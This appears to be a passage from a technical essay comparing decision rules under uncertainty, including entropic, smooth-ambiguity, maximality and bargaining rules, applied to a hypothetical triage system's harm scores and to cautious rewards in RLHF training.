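With θ at 0.02, for example, the pessimist raises the weight on the consent interpretation from 0.1 to 0.37 when he assesses full treatment. This raises the treatment's expected harm to 38.4, but subtracting the penalty of 13.3 for changing the weight leaves 25.1. As θ rises, the system switches to partial treatment at about 0.019 and to waiting at about 0.048.

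The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced this rule in 2001 for decision makers who have a best guess about the probabilities but don't fully trust it. They called the resulting preferences multiplier preferences. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, derives them from axioms about choice. (In these papers θ is the price itself, so a higher θ means less caution.)

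Strzalecki also suggests measuring the parameter by how much more a person would pay to bet on Ellsberg's known urn than on the unknown one. Triage designers could similarly ask themselves what certain amount of harm would be as bad as an act that does either 0 or 60 points of harm, depending on which of two equally credible interpretations is right. An answer below about 38 implies full treatment for our patient, one between 38 and 47 implies partial treatment, and a higher one implies waiting. This question seems easier to answer than one about θ, though thoughtful designers could still give answers on either side of 38.

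### Is the entropic rule just averaging?

Minimising (1/θ) log Z is the same as minimising Z, and Z is an average. The entropic system therefore behaves like an averaging system that replaces each harm score h with exp(θh), which gives large harms disproportionate weight. Strzalecki points out that the two can't be told apart from choices whose outcomes depend only on the unknown state of the world.

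This gives the rule an advantage over the others so far. As long as the system judges each trade together with the harm it already faces, it is as protected as an averaging system against sure loss when it gets news about the interpretations. But it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. In Strzalecki's account, multiplier preferences produce those choices only because the agent treats known odds differently, averaging over them in the ordinary way before it applies the exponential.

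An agent that does this can make a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. In the earlier case with two interpretations, a coin toss between treating (0 and 60) and waiting (60 and 0) beat a third option that scored 35 on both. If the interpretations are equally credible, an agent holding the third option will accept 4 extra points of harm to swap it for the toss. Once the coin has landed, the agent's new option scores about 47 if θ is 0.05, so it will accept another 10 points to get the third option back. However the coin lands, the agent ends up with the option it started with and 14 more points of harm. Designers can avoid this by applying the exponential to coin tosses as well as interpretations.

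The scale of the scores matters more than it does for averaging, because doubling every score has the same effect on the choice as doubling θ. This can be an advantage. With θ at 0.05, the system waits before giving our patient major treatment, but if all the scores are a tenth as large, it treats at once. Hill's proposal needed a separate schedule of caution to get the same two choices. But this sensitivity to scale also makes the choice depend on how the designers group decisions. With θ at 0.005, a system that considers one patient at a time gives full treatment. If it must choose one policy for ten identical patients and adds up the harm, every score is ten times as large, so it makes all ten wait.

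### The rule in language-model training

Hahami and colleagues, in their June 2026 paper, derive the same formula for language-model training, with uncertain rewards in place of harms. Developers who use RLHF already charge the model for straying from its original behaviour, at a rate β. The paper proposes using the same β as the pessimist's price, which would leave no extra parameter to choose. If the uncertainty about an answer's reward follows a bell curve, the cautious reward is then

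mean − variance / (2β).

This is convenient, but Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two parameters serve different purposes and needn't be equal. A triage system that isn't training a model also has no β to reuse.

Starting from a Bayesian approach, they also derive a formula with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. The caution therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from the mathematics alone.

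The paper's results are theoretical. It illustrates them with ten reward models, eight of which rate a suspect answer highly while two flag it, but it doesn't train a language model with the rule. For small ensembles, it recommends the bell-curve formula over the exact one, although with only five reward models the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. It also warns that the variance is useful only if it tracks real uncertainty. Standard training makes this harder because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

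The bell-curve shortcut works badly for the triage table. For harm, the shortcut is mean + θ × variance / 2, and the variances are 705 for full treatment, 81 for waiting and 246 for partial treatment. It underrates the one very high score in the consent column, so it picks full treatment instead of partial treatment when θ is 0.02, and partial treatment instead of waiting when θ is 0.05. The shortcut is also unnecessary, because the system's three interpretations are the whole list, not a sample.

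*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses the same exponential weights to emphasise the parts of the training text with the highest losses. It limits the KL divergence instead of penalising it at a fixed rate. Strzalecki notes that the version with a limit is a case of maxmin expected utility, so it lacks the protection against sure loss that a fixed-rate penalty provides.

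### Separating what the agent believes from how cautious it is

When a maxmin agent has a wide credal set, an observer can't tell whether it knows very little or is just very cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. Their agent has a belief μ about which probability distribution is correct, and a function φ that represents its attitude to that uncertainty. For harms, the score is

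the average, weighted by μ, of φ(expected harm under each distribution).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ curves upward, the agent dislikes options whose expected harm varies a lot between distributions. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts and has an opinion about each expert's credibility. They also show that the rule approaches maxmin expected utility as this aversion grows to infinity.

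The designers of a triage system can use this model in two ways. They can average over medical outcomes under each interpretation, then apply φ to the differences between interpretations. This gives the entropic rule if φ is exponential. Or they can average over interpretations first and apply φ to their doubts about the credences.

The difference is large. Suppose the designers think the right credence in the consent interpretation is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, with the rest split two to one as before. The expected harm of full treatment is then either 6.7 or 23.3. With an exponential φ and θ at 0.05, full treatment scores only 16.7, and the system treats the patient. It doesn't switch to partial treatment until θ reaches about 0.53, and it never waits. When φ was applied directly to the interpretations, a θ of 0.05 was enough to make the system wait. If the only reason for caution is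 that nobody can defend the figure of 0.1, the second method is appropriate, and it mostly supports treating.

*Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes doubts about the prior over a family of models from doubts about the models themselves. Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the smooth model an axiomatic foundation and study a special case in which the agent believes data can reveal the true distribution. That case doesn't fit interpretations of harm.

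### Returning more than one option

The rules so far select one option unless there is a tie, whereas permissive rules can return several. The permissive rule described earlier, called maximality, excludes an option only if another beats it under every distribution. E-admissibility is stricter and permits only options that have the lowest expected harm under at least one distribution in the credal set.

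In Troffaes's coin example, E-admissibility permits three bets because each is best for some part of the range of probabilities. Two are the bets that the worst-case agent mixed earlier, and the third pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails. Maximality also permits a sure payment of 2.35, because no single bet beats it throughout the range. The two rules agree whenever there are only two options or the agent can randomise.

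They also agree on the triage table with ε-contamination. Full treatment is the only permitted option until ε reaches about 0.097. Partial treatment is then permitted too, and above about 0.167 every option is. These rules need only comparable units, and they permit more than one option when the credences don't settle the choice, which is useful if a doctor is available to make the decision.

A long list of permitted options isn't much help to the doctor, so Nakharutai and colleagues let the user limit its length. In their example, maximality permits four out of five options. If the limit is one, a rule based on regret returns the fourth option, which does reasonably well in every state. If the limit is two, it returns the first and second instead. This makes sense for a rule that evaluates whole lists, but a doctor might be surprised to see the best single option disappear when the list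 gets longer.

A permissive agent can also end up with a sure loss. With ε at 0.1, a triage system may swap full treatment for partial treatment, then swap back to full treatment with one extra point of harm. The rule permits both swaps but requires neither.

### Letting the interpretations bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties negotiating over what the agent will do. If the negotiation fails, the result is a disagreement point, with harm dᵢ according to theory i. The agent picks the option that maximises the Nash product

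(d₁ − h₁)^p₁ × (d₂ − h₂)^p₂ × … × (dₙ − hₙ)^pₙ,

and it considers only options that no theory ranks below the disagreement point. Multiplying one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies every product by the same amount, so the theories don't need a common scale. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either.

Nobody knows what would happen if interpretations of harm failed to agree, so the designers have to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. The options include lotteries, and the result for the triage patient is a lottery in each of these cases.

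| Disagreement point | Full treatment | Wait | Partial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst available score on each interpretation (30, 45, 90) | 83% | 2% | 14% |
| A score of 100 on every interpretation | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Each interpretation dictates the choice with a probability equal to its credence | 90% | 10% | 0% |

In the first case, a system that can't randomise gets no guidance, because each option is the worst on some interpretation and so every product is zero.

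Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging. One of their reasons concerns James, who can't decide whether to give to a poverty charity or an animal charity. Bargaining can justify splitting his money, which many people would want to do. But if the good done is proportional to the money, bargaining treats tossing a weighted coin and giving everything to one charity as equally good, and people who like splitting generally disagree.

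Their other reason is that the result depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to help the homeless or to reduce extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters much more. If she bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a fair coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she should follow common-sense morality on the killing and utilitarianism on the donation, so she lets the two die and donates to reduce extinction risk. The second result seems much better, but an agent can't bargain over all its decisions at once.

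Bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than averaging, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this the most plausible reason to resist their verdict. But it isn't immune, since with some disagreement points a theory with 1% of the credence can determine the choice.

### How the rules compare

The scale column uses the earlier distinction between comparable units and comparable levels. The last column assumes that the system judges each trade as it comes, without looking ahead.

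| Rule | Uses credences? | Common scale needed | Free parameter | Sure loss from a sequence of choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Yes | Units | None | No, if credences and scale stay fixed |
| Minimax regret | No | Units | None | Yes, if the available options change |
| Alpha-maxmin | Only with a credal set | Units and levels | Weight on the worst case | Yes |
| Expected shortfall | Yes | Units and levels | Share of credence | Yes |
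| ε-contamination | Yes | Units and levels | ε | Yes, unless the set suits the order of the news |
| Entropic | Yes | Units and levels | θ | Not from news about interpretations; yes if it averages over coin tosses first |
| Smooth ambiguity | Yes | Units and levels | φ | Yes, if it makes Ellsberg's choices |
| E-admissibility and maximality | Yes, as a range | Units | Size of the credal set | Permitted but never required |
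| Bargaining | Yes | None | Disagreement point | Yes, if it pays for a new lottery each time one is settled |
| Worst-case | No | Levels | None | Not from news; yes if it counts a coin toss as a hedge |
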